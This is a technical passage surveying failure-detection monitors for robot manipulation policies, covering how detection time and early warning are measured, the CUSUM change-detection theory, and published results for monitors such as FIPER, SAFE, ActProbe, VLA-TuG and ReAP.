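To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, Podolinsky and colleagues plot this rate against the false-positive rate. They take the area under the curve up to a false-positive rate of 40% and divide it by 0.4. They stop at 40% because they consider a monitor with more false alarms impractical. A monitor that raised an alarm at the first step of randomly chosen runs would score 20%, whereas guessing usually scores 50% when the area covers the whole curve.

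Early-window AUROC sounds similar but needs no failure times. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. The early-window version uses only the first part of each run, for example the first 30%. One way to write it is

P(highest score in the window of a failed run > highest score in the window of a successful run).

According to Podolinsky and colleagues, Huang and colleagues used a measure of this kind for ActProbe. The measure shows how well the scores separate failures from successes early on, but not when an alarm would come.

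The window also needs to keep a run's length from revealing its outcome. In the LIBERO simulator, a successful run ends when the task is complete, while a failed run continues until the time limit, so a monitor that only counted seconds could separate them perfectly. *SAFE* (2025), which introduced the probe of that name, avoids this by cutting every run to the length of the shortest run of the same task. A window of 30% of each run would not fully solve the problem, because it would still be longer for longer runs.

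### How to count a missed failure

A missed failure has no alarm time, so researchers have to decide how to treat it when averaging alarm times. Römer and colleagues average over detected failures only. *ReAP* and *SAFE* give a missed failure a value of one, as if the alarm had come at the end of the run. *ReAP* otherwise follows the evaluation method of Römer and colleagues, so the difference is easy to overlook.

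Suppose an arm drops a glass in ten runs, and each run continues to the 20-second limit. The drop happens at 3 seconds in four runs and at 12 seconds in the other six. Monitor A detects only the four early drops, with alarms at 2, 2, 4 and 4 seconds. Monitor B raises an alarm at 10 seconds in every run. Neither monitor raises an alarm in any successful run.

| Measure | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
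| Detection time, detected failures only | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Detection time, missed failures count as one | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Time-weighted accuracy | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Early true-positive rate | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Monitor A seems very early if its average detection time excludes the six failures it missed, and late if it includes them. Römer and colleagues guard against this by putting a detection time in brackets if the monitor detects fewer than 40% of failures or raises alarms in more than 60% of successful runs. Monitor A detects exactly 40%, so its detection time of 0.15 would appear without brackets. Time-weighted accuracy avoids the problem because a missed failure adds nothing to the sum whether it is included or not.

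The choice also changes the order of real monitors. *ReAP* reports the balanced accuracy, the time-weighted accuracy and the detection time D of each monitor, and the share of failures detected follows from these:

share detected = 1 − D + 2 · (balanced accuracy − TWA).

In *ReAP*'s tests on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks, the version of SAFE with memory has a detection time of 0.89 with the OpenVLA policy, and FIPER has 0.81. By the formula, SAFE detected about 16% of the failures and FIPER about 69%. Under the rule of Römer and colleagues, which averages over detected failures only, SAFE's detection time falls to about 0.32 and FIPER's to about 0.73. This makes SAFE much earlier than FIPER, although it is later under *ReAP*'s rule.

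The length of the run can also mean two things. Römer and colleagues divide the time of the alarm by the maximum length allowed, while *ReAP* divides it by the run's actual length. The results are the same if every failed run continues to the limit. But if a block falls off the table and the researchers stop the run after 10 of the 40 seconds allowed, an alarm at 8 seconds counts as 0.2 under the first definition and 0.8 under the second.

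### When did the run fail?

For *SAFE*, people watched videos of the failed runs and marked when each failure happened or when they would have taken over to prevent it. The time is easy to mark if the robot breaks something. But a robot that freezes may still recover, and one that misses a grasp may succeed on the next attempt, so the annotators marked these failures a few seconds after the robot got stuck or after it had retried a few times.

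Labeling a failure late makes alarms seem earlier than they are. If the arm freezes at 5 seconds and the annotator marks the failure at 8, an alarm at 7 seconds counts as early even though it came two seconds after the freeze. That delay is harmless if the arm is holding an empty cup, but if the arm was pouring, water has been running onto the counter for those two seconds.

Some runs look fine throughout and fail only because time runs out. The annotators marked these failures at the end of the run, so any alarm during such a run counts as early. A plot in *SAFE* shows a jump in failures at the time limit for some policies.

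Podolinsky and colleagues used a vision-language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to label their videos. The model first processed the whole run to estimate the type and time of the failure, then processed a slowed clip around that time to choose a single frame. The failure time is when the mistake that caused the failure first becomes apparent. If there is no single mistake, it is when a human operator would take over. If the robot is just too slow, it is the end of the run. The labelling cost less than $50 in total, or about one cent per failed run.

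Runs that failed only because they were too slow made up 0.2% to 2.7% of the failures in the datasets, so they hardly affect the results. Runs in which the robot got stuck or made no progress were more common, at 12% of failures on the real robot and 14% to 30% in simulation.

To test how much their results depend on the labeled failure times, Podolinsky and colleagues shifted all of them later, by one second and by two. In simulation on LIBERO-X, their probe stayed ahead of SAFE, although SAFE gained more from the shift. On the real robot, where their probe had led by less than one percentage point on unfamiliar tasks, a one-second shift put SAFE ahead. Because the test shifted every run by the same amount, it does not show what happens if some labels are too early and others too late, or if all of them should be earlier, which would turn some early alarms into late ones.

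### From fractions to seconds

A normalised detection time does not show whether an alarm could have prevented harm. The argument has four steps:

1. An alarm prevents harm only if the lead time is at least as long as the response time, and both are in seconds.
2. The response time does not depend on the length of the run. An arm that stops in 120 milliseconds does so in a 10-second run and in a 60-second run.
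3. The same fraction corresponds to different times in different runs. An alarm that comes 1% of a run before the harm gives a lead time of 100 milliseconds in the 10-second run, which is too short for this arm, and 600 milliseconds in the 60-second run, which is enough.
4. Normalised detection time counts from the start of the run, not back from the harm. In a 60-second run, an alarm at 0.20 is useless if the glass broke at 0.10, while an alarm at 0.90 comes three seconds early if the glass breaks at 0.95.

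A monitor can therefore have a better normalised detection time than another and still prevent less harm. Time-weighted accuracy has the same weakness. In the fourth step, it gives the useless alarm 0.8 and the useful one 0.1.

Normalised times are useful for averaging over tasks of different lengths. If all the runs are equally long and two monitors detect the same failures, the one with the lower average normalised detection time also gives more warning on average. But this ranking doesn't show whether either monitor is fast enough.

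A measure for safety would instead count the alarms that leave enough time:

in-time rate = (runs with t_harm − t_alarm ≥ response time) / (runs with harm).

The early true-positive rate equals the in-time rate when the response takes no time and the harm comes at the annotated failure time. In the ten-run example, suppose the response is to lower the glass to the counter, which takes 1.5 seconds. Monitor A's two early alarms come one second before the drop, so its in-time rate is zero. Monitor B's six early alarms come two seconds before the drop, so its in-time rate is 60%. If lowering the glass took three seconds, both in-time rates would be zero, but the values in the table would not change.

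### Converting a published result

*ReAP*'s own monitor has a detection time of 0.33 with OpenVLA on LIBERO-10. By the formula above, it detected about 81% of the failures, on average 17% of the way through the run. Podolinsky and colleagues used the same ten tasks with a time limit of 25.9 seconds. If *ReAP* used the same limit, these alarms came an average of 4.4 seconds after the start.

Calculating the lead time also requires knowing when each run failed. In the LIBERO-10 runs of Podolinsky and colleagues, the average failure time ranged from 4.4 to 15.2 seconds, depending on the type of mistake, excluding runs that were merely too slow. An alarm at 4.4 seconds could therefore come at the moment of failure or more than ten seconds before it. These failure times come from other policies, so they give only a rough idea of the range.

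*ReAP*'s main results do not pair each alarm with a failure time, although a supplementary analysis uses approximate failure times from another model, Qwen3.5-9B. *ReAP* also does not report response times, because the alarms did not change what the robot did, even in the tests on a real robot.

*SAFE* does not give the number of timesteps per second, so its alarm times cannot be converted to seconds. In one of its real-robot tasks, the arm has 350 timesteps to pick up a knife and put it on a plate. An alarm 40% of the way through would come after 140 timesteps, which is 14 seconds at 10 timesteps per second but 2.8 seconds at 50.

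Researchers could fill most of these gaps with little extra work. They already record the time of each alarm, so they could publish that time, measured in seconds, along with the failure time, the control rate and the length of the run. Readers could then calculate the in-time rate for their own robot's response time.

### Failure times and harm

All these benchmarks label task failure, not injury or damage. The closest to harm is Podolinsky and colleagues' category for runs in which the robot knocks over, pushes away or drops an object. It covers about 24 of the 254 failures on their real robot, with an average failure time of 4.9 seconds. Their public dataset of 3,180 simulated runs contains roughly 186 more.

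These runs would be a good starting point for a dataset that times harm, but someone would have to relabel them to separate harmless failures, such as pushing a block aside, from those that probably cause damage, such as pushing a glass off the table. The failure time also marks the mistake rather than the damage. If a gripper lets go of a glass at table height, the glass hits the floor about 0.4 seconds after the mistake is visible. An alarm during that time counts as late, even though it would be useful to a robot that could still catch the glass.

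Measuring how early a detector warns of injuries would require new labels on successful runs as well as failed ones. In *SAFE*, annotators and Gemini marked failure times only in runs that failed, so a run in which the arm delivers the glass but pins the cook's fingers would have no marked time.

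## Why faster alarms cost more false alarms

An engineer can speed up almost any monitor by lowering its alarm threshold, but the robot will then stop more often when nothing is wrong. Statisticians first studied this trade-off in quality control, where an inspector wants to know as soon as possible when a production line starts to go wrong. Their theory, quickest change detection, gives the shortest average delay that any monitor can achieve at a given rate of false alarms.

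### The CUSUM rule

Suppose a monitor takes one reading per policy step. The readings normally vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, but once something goes wrong, they vary around 1 with the same spread. A single reading of 1.4 is weak evidence of a problem, because about one normal reading in twelve is at least that high.

In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed a way to add up such weak evidence, the cumulative sum or CUSUM rule. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, give it in a form that works as follows:

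1. For each new reading, calculate how much likelier it is after the change than before, and take the natural logarithm of that ratio. In this example, the result is simply the reading minus 0.5.
2. Add the result to a running total.
3. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

Written as a formula, the total after reading n is

W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + Z_n), with Z_n = ln[f₁(X_n)/f₀(X_n)],

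where f₀ and f₁ are the probability densities of a reading before and after the change. If the readings are 0.1, 1.4, −0.2, 1.6, 0.9 and 2.1, the total goes from 0 to 0.9, 0.2, 1.3, 1.7 and 3.3. Without the reset in step 3, an hour of normal readings at one per 400 milliseconds would bring the total to about −4,500, and a real change would have to make up for all of that before it could trigger an alarm.

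### The shortest possible delay

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, worked out how good such a rule can be. He measured false alarms by γ, the mean number of samples until an alarm when nothing is wrong. For the delay, he took the average number of samples from the change to the alarm, in the worst case for when the change comes and what the readings were before it. For large γ, the shortest possible delay is about

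ln(γ)/I samples,

and CUSUM achieves it. I is the average evidence that one sample adds after the change, which is 0.5 in the example.

The logarithm arises because chance rarely produces strong evidence. If the monitor starts counting at one fixed sample, the probability that normal readings ever push the total up to ln(γ) is at most 1/γ. CUSUM in effect starts a new count at every sample, and Lorden proved that false alarms then come at least γ samples apart on average. After a change, the total climbs by I per sample, so reaching the threshold takes about ln(γ)/I samples.

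Suppose the engineer accepts one false alarm per eight-hour shift. At one sample per 400 milliseconds, a shift contains 72,000 samples. The logarithm of 72,000 is 11.2, so the delay is about 22 samples, or 9 seconds. A force sensor that takes 1,000 readings per second produces 28.8 million samples in a shift. The logarithm of that number is 17.2, so the delay is about 34 samples, or 34 milliseconds.

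If the monitor samples quickly, making false alarms rarer therefore adds little delay. Even at the slower rate, making them ten times rarer adds only 4.6 samples, or 1.8 seconds. But when a pan lands in front of the glass, the monitor on the arm that brakes evenly has 140 milliseconds to raise an alarm. At one sample per 400 milliseconds, it gets at most one reading in that time. That reading would have to supply all 11.2 units of evidence, which in this example requires a jump of 4.7 standard deviations instead of one.

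Some signals allow faster detection than others. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies Lorden's formula to a monitor that detects when a language model starts to make things up. The monitor's 33 measurements per token (a word or part of a word) supply about 3.5 units of evidence, so with one false alarm per 100 tokens the minimum delay is only 1.3 tokens. A camera monitor may recognise a pan at once but need many images to detect that a grip is slowly loosening.

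### How far to trust the formula

The formula is an approximation for very large γ. In the example, a threshold of 11.2 would cause a false alarm about once in 50 hours. The engineer could lower it to about 9.3, which gives one false alarm per shift and cuts the average delay to about 19 samples, or 7.6 seconds. According to Bartroff and Tartakovsky, Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM tuned this way is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure for any γ.

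That delay is an average. Because the readings are noisy, roughly one alarm in ten would take longer than 12 seconds. A designer who has to show that the alarm comes in time needs to know how long these slower alarms take.

The formula also assumes that samples are independent, but readings a millisecond apart seldom are. If vibration pushes one force reading up, it probably pushes up the next few too, so they add little new evidence. Sampling faster helps only if the extra readings add new evidence. In 1998, Lai extended Lorden's bound to many dependent processes, with I as the evidence that each further sample adds in the long run. *Quickest Change Point Detection with Measurements over a Lossy Link* (2025) uses that extension for readings that can get lost before reaching the monitor. If each force reading adds only a twentieth of the assumed evidence, I falls to 0.025 and the delay rises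 from 34 milliseconds to about 0.7 seconds.

### Starting from the deadline

A robot designer usually knows the time-to-harm and wants to know how many false alarms it will cost to meet it. Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, treats the problem in this direction, fixing the required delay and minimising the frequency of false alarms. For the readings above, at one per 400 milliseconds, a tuned CUSUM gives roughly these results:

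| Average delay allowed | One false alarm about every |
|---|---|
| 2 s | 20 seconds |
| 4 s | 5 minutes |
| 6 s | 1 hour |
| 8 s | 13 hours |

Each two seconds taken off the delay makes false alarms roughly twelve times as frequent. With this signal, a home robot that had to meet a two-second deadline would stop every 20 seconds, which would make it useless. The designer needs a more informative sensor, a faster one, or a task that leaves more time.

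CUSUM also requires a description of the readings after the change, which is rarely available for learned monitors. Lorden showed that a variant that tests a range of possible changes is asymptotically as fast, but the engineer still has to specify the range with a few parameters. Nobody can do that for all the ways a robot might mishandle a glass, so monitors for learned policies mostly look for departures from successful runs.

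### How FIPER works

FIPER, the monitor that Römer and colleagues developed, is a well-documented example. At every policy step, it does the following:

1. The policy's own image encoder turns the latest camera images into an embedding, a list of 64 to 512 numbers. FIPER passes the embedding to the two networks described earlier, and the distance between their outputs is the first score. This technique is called random network distillation.
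2. The policy samples a batch of 30 to 256 action chunks. For each future moment in the chunk, FIPER divides the space around the planned gripper positions into cells and calculates the entropy, −Σ p·log₂ p, where p is the share of positions in each cell. The sum over all moments in the chunk is the second score, the action-chunk entropy.
3. FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window of recent policy steps.
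4. It compares both sums with thresholds calibrated on successful runs, and raises an alarm only if both are too high.

Römer and colleagues use embeddings because the encoder has learned to drop visual details that do not matter to the policy. In their tests, the same technique performed much worse on raw images.

Entropy can distinguish a harmless split between two routes from scattered plans. Suppose the policy samples 32 plans for passing the fruit bowl. If all 32 positions for a given moment fall in one cell, the entropy is 0. If half fall in one cell to the left of the bowl and half in one cell to the right, it is 1 bit. If each falls in a different cell, it is 5 bits. A measure of spread such as the variance could rate the left-right split as more uncertain than the scattered plans.

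### Results on five tasks

In the three simulated tasks, a robot pushes two blocks into matching boxes, places a block on a target area, or pushes a T-shaped object into position. In the two real-world tasks, robots fold a rope into a pretzel and push a chair under a table. Römer and colleagues provoked failures by changing the sizes, starting positions or target positions of objects, and by rotating the rope. They calibrated FIPER on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one.

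| Task | Test runs | Failures caught | Successes left alone | Balanced accuracy | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 400 | 75% | 57% | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Stacking blocks | 800 | 84% | 62% | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Pushing a T | 300 | 98% | 44% | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Folding a rope | 20 | 100% | 70% | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Pushing a chair | 20 | 100% | 93% | 0.96 | 0.27 |

FIPER's accuracy averages 0.78 and its detection time averages 0.30 of the time limit, which would be 6 seconds for a 20-second limit. The most accurate of the four earlier methods in the comparison averaged 0.69 and 0.35. But FIPER's average gives each task equal weight, even though the two real tasks had only 20 test runs each. On the three simulated tasks alone, its accuracy averages 0.70. Römer and colleagues chose each method's window length and threshold type by its results on these same tasks, so all the methods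 may do somewhat worse on a new one.

FIPER raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs on average. A robot repeating a 20-second task for eight hours would finish 1,440 runs, and at that rate about 500 would include a false alarm, compared with one in the CUSUM example. The rate would probably be lower in a familiar kitchen, since many of the test runs took place in altered conditions. Even so, few robot owners would accept so many false alarms in exchange for early warnings if every alarm meant a full stop.

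### Requiring both signals or only one

The researchers also tested a version of FIPER that raises an alarm whenever either score is too high, using three types of threshold. A constant threshold stays the same for the whole run. A band follows the typical course of the score in successful runs, with a margin wide enough to cover entire runs. A per-step threshold is set using only the scores that successful runs had at the same step, which usually makes it the lowest of the three.

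| Alarm requires | Threshold | Detection time | Failures caught | Successes left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | Band | 0.47 | 72% | 84% |
| Both scores | Constant | 0.45 | 59% | 87% |
| Both scores | Per step | 0.30 | 91% | 65% |
| Either score | Constant | 0.20 | 93% | 43% |
| Either score | Band | 0.08 | 98% | 18% |
| Either score | Per step | 0.02 | 100% | 5% |

Earlier alarms come with more false alarms almost throughout the table. With a constant threshold, raising an alarm on either score instead of requiring both cuts the detection time from 0.45 to 0.20, but the share of successful runs with a false alarm rises from 13% to 57%. The version in the last row detects every failure almost immediately because it raises an alarm in nearly every run. Its time-weighted accuracy is 0.51, hardly better than the 0.5 of a useless monitor.

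Some versions are more efficient than others, though. Requiring both scores to cross a per-step threshold catches 91% of failures, against 93% when either score can cross a constant threshold, and it avoids false alarms in 65% of successful runs instead of 43%. But it detects failures later, at 0.30 of the run instead of 0.20, a delay of two seconds in a 20-second run. The second score adds information, as a better sensor would. For example, an unfamiliar tablecloth may raise the image score while the plans stay consistent.

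Whether those two seconds matter depends on the task. Römer and colleagues suggest accepting either score if a failure could endanger people or damage something expensive. They prefer a more conservative setting in a warehouse, where a misplaced parcel is seldom dangerous and a person has to check every false alarm.

### One step, a window or the whole run

A monitor can base each decision on the latest score alone, on a window of recent scores, or on the total since the start of the run. In quality control, the older Shewhart charts use only the latest score. Bourazas explains in *SPC slides 7* that these charts work well for large, abrupt shifts but ignore the recent history that would reveal a small, persistent one.

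Suppose a monitor's score is normally 1 per step and rises to 3 during a failure. Successful runs last 50 steps, and in each of them a reflection raises the score to 5 for a single step. To avoid false alarms, a single-step threshold has to be at least 5, so the monitor never detects the failure. If the monitor instead sums the scores from the last five steps, the total is normally 5 and the reflection raises it to 9. A threshold of 9 avoids the false alarm, and the total exceeds it three steps into a failure, whenever the failure begins.

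The total over a whole successful run reaches 54. If a failure begins after ten steps, the total takes another 15 steps to pass 54. A robot that works normally but slowly, without any reflection, would trigger the alarm at step 55 only because it is still running.

Römer and colleagues found the same pattern. Using only the latest score caused false alarms in most successful runs and made detection only slightly faster. Adding up the scores over the whole run sometimes improved accuracy, but the alarms came much later. This method did best on tasks where failed runs lasted much longer than successful ones, and they conclude that it detects failed runs mainly by their length.

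CUSUM also keeps a running total, but it subtracts an allowance at every step and never lets the total fall below zero. In the example, an allowance of 2 per step would keep the total at zero in normal operation. The reflection would raise it to 3, and the failure would push it above 3 after four steps, almost as fast as with the window. The engineer has to choose an allowance instead of a window length, which again requires some idea of how large the change will be.

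The best window length varied between methods. FIPER's main results use a window of 25 policy steps for one score and 50 for the other. A run of the chair task lasts at most 22 policy steps, so both windows covered the entire run. FIPER could still raise early alarms there because its per-step threshold compares each sum with the sums from successful runs at the same step. A long window suits this test better than the kitchen, where a robot has less than one policy step to react to a slipping glass.

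### Why the guarantee does not cover delay

Römer and colleagues prove that FIPER's false-positive rate stays below a chosen bound, such as 5%, if FIPER uses the constant threshold or the band. Calibration ensures that each score exceeds its threshold in at most 5% of successful runs. An alarm requires both scores to exceed their thresholds, so false alarms also occur in at most 5% of successful runs.

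Such a bound covers only successful runs. Requiring a second score can only remove or delay alarms, and the bound still holds even if the removed alarms were correct. Lorden could calculate a minimum delay because he assumed a known distribution of readings after the change. Conformal calibration doesn't need that assumption, which makes it practical for robots, but without it there is no basis for calculating a delay or the share of failures missed. Some of the forecasting methods in the next section aim for guarantees on both false alarms and early detection.

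The guarantee does not apply to the results with the average detection time of 0.30 either, because they use the per-step threshold. If 5% of successful runs exceeded such a threshold at each of 50 steps, and the steps were independent, 92% of the runs would exceed it at least once. Neighbouring scores are closely related, especially with long windows, so the real rate is much lower. The measured rate was still 35%, although the researchers set the thresholds for false-positive rates of 1% to 10%.

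Even the two thresholds that the proof covers gave false alarms in 13% and 16% of successful runs. The proof assumes conditions match those during calibration, but the tests deliberately changed them. It also requires separate runs for training the image score and for calibration, but the researchers used the same runs for both. They suggest separate and larger sets of runs might bring the rates closer to the target.

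## Forecasting failure before it happens

FIPER learns only from successful runs, so its alarm means only that something looks unusual. A monitor that also learns from failed runs can learn what tends to come before a failure. Among such monitors, SAFE, ActProbe and VLA-TuG detect signs of trouble in the policy's own signals, while ReAP, Foresight and ContactGuard predict what the next commands will lead to and score the predicted result.

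| Monitor | Input | Training label for a failed run | Looks ahead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Policy's hidden states | Failure at every step | Outcome of the run |
| ActProbe | Chunks, elapsed time, instruction | Failure at every step | Outcome of the run |
| VLA-TuG | Policy's hidden states | Failure up to the mistake, later steps left out | The mistake |
| ReAP | Images, next commands | Rises steadily from 0 to 1 | 1 or 10 commands |
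| Foresight | Images, next chunk | Failure at every step, weighted to favour early alarms | One chunk, then the outcome |
| ContactGuard | Current observation, planned commands | Labelled clips of grasps | Just after contact |

### Reading signs of trouble from the policy

A VLA converts images and an instruction into hidden states, which are long lists of numbers, before it computes any commands. SAFE's probe reads these hidden states at every policy call and outputs a failure score. During training, every step of a failed run is labeled a failure, including the steps before anything went wrong. One version of the probe scores each step separately, while another uses a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier steps. The alarm threshold is a band like the one in the FIPER tests.

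ActProbe works without access to the inside of the policy. Huang and colleagues calculate two numbers from each new chunk:

- The disagreement is the average squared difference between the old chunk and the new one over the moments that both cover.
- The size is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the commands in the chunk. Normal progress tends to consist of small, smooth motions, while oversized corrections often precede a failure.

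OpenVLA outputs one command at a time, so its chunks never overlap, and the disagreement is the difference between successive commands. A recurrent network with about 24,000 parameters takes as input the two numbers, the share of the time limit that has passed, and an encoding of the instruction. It learns from the same kind of labels as SAFE. The alarm goes off when the highest score so far passes a fixed threshold, which conformal calibration sets for a false-positive rate of 15% by default.

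Huang and colleagues also applied the probe to recordings of a humanoid robot picking up a yellow pear and a milk carton. They had trained and calibrated it entirely in simulation, with a different kind of robot. The probe classified 11 of 24 attempts correctly, compared with 5 for SAFE and 1 for a simplified version of STAC. But each attempt either succeeded or failed, so the better of two fixed strategies, always raising an alarm or never raising one, would have classified at least 12 correctly.

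Like SAFE, Podolinsky and colleagues' probe, VLA-TuG, reads hidden states. At each policy call, it averages the signals from the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction, and passes the result to a recurrent network. It also estimates which of ten failure types is coming, such as a failed grasp or a wrong object.

The main difference from SAFE is in the labels. Podolinsky and colleagues label every step up to the mistake as a failure and leave out the rest of the run. Once a glass has fallen, the hidden states reflect a run that has already failed, and a probe trained on them may learn to recognise failures rather than predict them.

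They tested this choice on LIBERO-X, a set of 218 simulated tasks, using their early-detection area, on which random alarms at the first step score about 20%. On skills absent from training, such as pushing a button or stacking objects, VLA-TuG scored 39.0%. The same network scored only 21.6% when the researchers labelled every step of a failed run as a failure. On LIBERO-10, with the policy π0.5, the whole-run labels did slightly better on unseen tasks, 52.0% against 47.9%, but those scores varied by 15 to 21 points between splits of the data, so the difference is weak evidence.

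Huang and colleagues instead made the labels rise gradually over a failed run, and found that no labeling method was consistently best. It is still unclear how best to label the early part of a failed run.

### Bounding false alarms and missed warnings together

Conformal calibration controls only false alarms. Podolinsky and colleagues add a bound on missed warnings, which requires failed runs with annotated failure times. They use a statistical method called Learn-then-Test, which works as follows:

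1. The engineer chooses two targets, such as false alarms in at most 20% of successful runs and early alarms in at least 35% of failed ones.
2. The program tries a series of thresholds on held-out runs and counts the false alarms and the failures without an early alarm.
3. For each threshold, it assumes that the true rate misses a target and calculates how likely such a good count would be by luck.
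4. It accepts the threshold only if luck is a very unlikely explanation for both counts.
5. Among the accepted thresholds, it picks the one with the most early detections. If it accepted none, it abstains.

With a probability of at least 90%, every threshold the test accepts meets both targets. To achieve this, the test divides the permitted 10% chance of error equally among the search's 40 starting points, allowing each at most 0.25%.

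This makes the calibration demanding. An engineer with 80 successful and 100 failed runs can certify a threshold for the targets in step 1 only if it causes at most 6 false alarms in the successful runs and at least 50 early alarms in the failed ones. Certifying a false-positive rate of 10% would take at least 57 successful runs, even if none of them triggered an alarm. Podolinsky and colleagues had 12 to 14 successful runs for each calibration on the real robot, which is too few to certify useful targets.

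The method was tested on 14 splits of the LIBERO-X data. The measured rates below cover only the splits in which it accepted a threshold.

| Targets: false alarms / early alarms | Abstained | Measured on familiar tasks | Measured on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most 15% / at least 15% | 7 of 14 | 5% / 39% | 10% / 27% |
| at most 20% / at least 35% | 7 of 14 | 10% / 58% | 16% / 37% |
| at most 30% / at least 45% | 7 of 14 | 15% / 68% | 25% / 51% |
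| at most 50% / at least 65% | 4 of 14 | 31% / 85% | 59% / 78% |

On familiar tasks, both targets held in every accepted split. On unseen tasks, where the proof no longer applies, the false-alarm target held in 40% to 86% of accepted splits and the early-alarm target in 57% to 90%.

Abstaining is useful because it warns the engineer before deployment that the monitor cannot do what the task requires. But the counts of 4 to 7 abstentions partly reflect how the researchers set up the test. For each false-alarm target, they looked for the highest early-alarm target that the method could certify in at least half of the 14 splits, so it could abstain at most seven times. With a false-alarm target of 10%, it certified none of the splits.

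Conformal calibration bounds the false-alarm rate averaged over many calibration sets. On familiar tasks, with a target of 20%, the average was 19.2%, so the bound held. The rate still exceeded the target in 43% of the splits, which Podolinsky and colleagues describe as a false sense of safety, and an engineer who calibrates a robot once has good reason to prefer the stricter guarantee. On unseen tasks the bound did not hold, and an average of 37% of successful runs had false alarms.

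With both bounds, an engineer can also calculate how often an alarm is right. About 58% of the calibration runs failed, so with the 20% and 35% targets, at least 71% of alarms come in runs that fail. In a kitchen where 5% of runs fail, the guaranteed minimum falls to 8%, or about one alarm in twelve.

### Predicting what the next commands will do

Suppose the glass is upright in the gripper and the next action chunk would swing it into the tap. The current image looks normal, and the policy may be consistent. A monitor that predicts the result of the chunk could raise an alarm before the arm moves.

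*ReAP* describes a monitor that forecasts failure and is trained in two stages. First, a network called the detector learns to compress the camera images into a short list of numbers and to turn that list into a risk score. The target score is 0 throughout a successful run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed one, because the early images of a failed run often look normal. Second, a predictor learns to forecast what the list will be after the robot carries out its next commands, given the current list and those commands. The detector's scoring part then turns the forecast into a predicted risk. The monitor raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk passes its threshold.

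The predictor forecasts 10 commands ahead, or one with OpenVLA. In two sets of simulated tasks with two policies each, the combined monitor had the highest time-weighted accuracy in all four comparisons, from 0.65 to 0.78. In tests on a real two-armed robot, the combined monitor led on stacking plates and picking up cubes, but SAFE did better on folding cloth.

The predictor's contribution to the monitor depends heavily on the policy. In one set of test runs with OpenVLA, the predictor and detector both raised an alarm in 41 of 75 failures. The predictor alone caught another 17, and the detector alone caught another 4. In a similar test with the policy π0, both raised an alarm in 38 failures, the predictor alone in another 4, and the detector alone in another 9.

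The commands matter to the forecast. When the researchers gave the predictor commands from another run of the same task, its balanced accuracy with OpenVLA fell from 0.76 to 0.67. But looking further ahead brought little benefit. With π0, time-weighted accuracy was 0.745 with a horizon of one command, 0.755 with 10 and 0.736 with 30.

The prediction horizon is also much shorter than the warning time. With OpenVLA, alarms for detected failures came on average 8% of a run before the failure, according to approximate failure times from another model. At 20 commands per second, that is about two seconds, while the predictor looks one twentieth of a second ahead. Most of the warning must therefore come from recognizing states that resemble the early stages of past failures, and hardly any from simulating the future.

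*Foresight* instead builds its world model on an image encoder trained on a huge collection of internet video. Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the encoder fixed and trained a predictor on robot runs. The predictor forecasts the encoder's representation of the scene after the policy's next chunk of actions. A second network then takes all the forecasts made so far in the run and outputs a failure score. The alarm threshold is a band like SAFE's.

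The history matters because the same image can mean different things at different points in a task. A cup on the counter is normal before a grasp but a sign of failure after a lift. On the real robots, a version that scored each forecast separately did little better than guessing (AUROC 0.50 to 0.59), while the version with history reached 0.87 to 0.93 in three of the four tests.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the monitor on BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of simulated household tasks in which successful runs averaged 8,557 steps. The monitor's balanced accuracy was 0.78, compared with 0.64 for the best earlier monitor. These figures use whichever threshold setting gave the best balanced accuracy in cross-validation. On AUROC, which needs no threshold, the lead was smaller, at 0.76 to 0.72. Both measures cover the whole run, so an alarm raised after a glass breaks counts as much as one raised before.

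ContactGuard, by Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi (2026), monitors only the grasp, not the rest of the task, such as carrying the glass. According to *ReAP*, a world model first learns from unlabelled robot runs, and a linear probe then learns from labelled clips of grasps to tell good predicted states from bad ones. When the gripper is about to close, the monitor predicts 30 steps ahead, past the moment of contact, and scores the result while the fingers are still apart. An alarm at that point leaves time to open the gripper and try again.

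### Why SAFE and ActProbe change places

Huang and colleagues found that ActProbe did better than SAFE on unseen tasks, but Podolinsky and colleagues found the opposite. For SAFE, the table gives the score, in per cent, of whichever of its two original versions did better on each test.

| Test on unseen tasks | Guessing | ActProbe | SAFE | VLA-TuG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Huang and colleagues: AUROC, first quarter of the run** | | | | |
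| π0, LIBERO | 50 | 71.4 | 59.2 | – |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 50 | 73.8 | 67.9 | – |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 50 | 76.3 | 61.5 | – |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 50 | 73.8 | 73.1 | – |
| **Podolinsky and colleagues: early-detection area** | | | | |
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 20 | 26.7 | 39.9 | 47.9 |
| GR00T, LIBERO-10 | 20 | 30.1 | 51.2 | 47.4 |
| GR00T, LIBERO-X, new tasks | 20 | 22.7 | 42.3 | 40.2 |
| GR00T, LIBERO-X, new combinations | 20 | 13.9 | 46.2 | 47.0 |
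| GR00T, LIBERO-X, new skills | 20 | 13.6 | 30.1 | 39.0 |
| GR00T, real robot | 20 | – | 25.1 | 25.8 |

Part of the reversal comes from the measures, because only those in the lower half of the table require an alarm before the annotated failure. When Podolinsky and colleagues moved all failure times two seconds later, ActProbe gained about 11 points on LIBERO-10 with π0.5, while the recurrent version of SAFE gained only 4. Many of ActProbe's alarms there must have come within two seconds after the mistake. Huang and colleagues say that ActProbe raises alarms before a failure becomes visible, but they measure alarm timing against the length of the run, not failure times.

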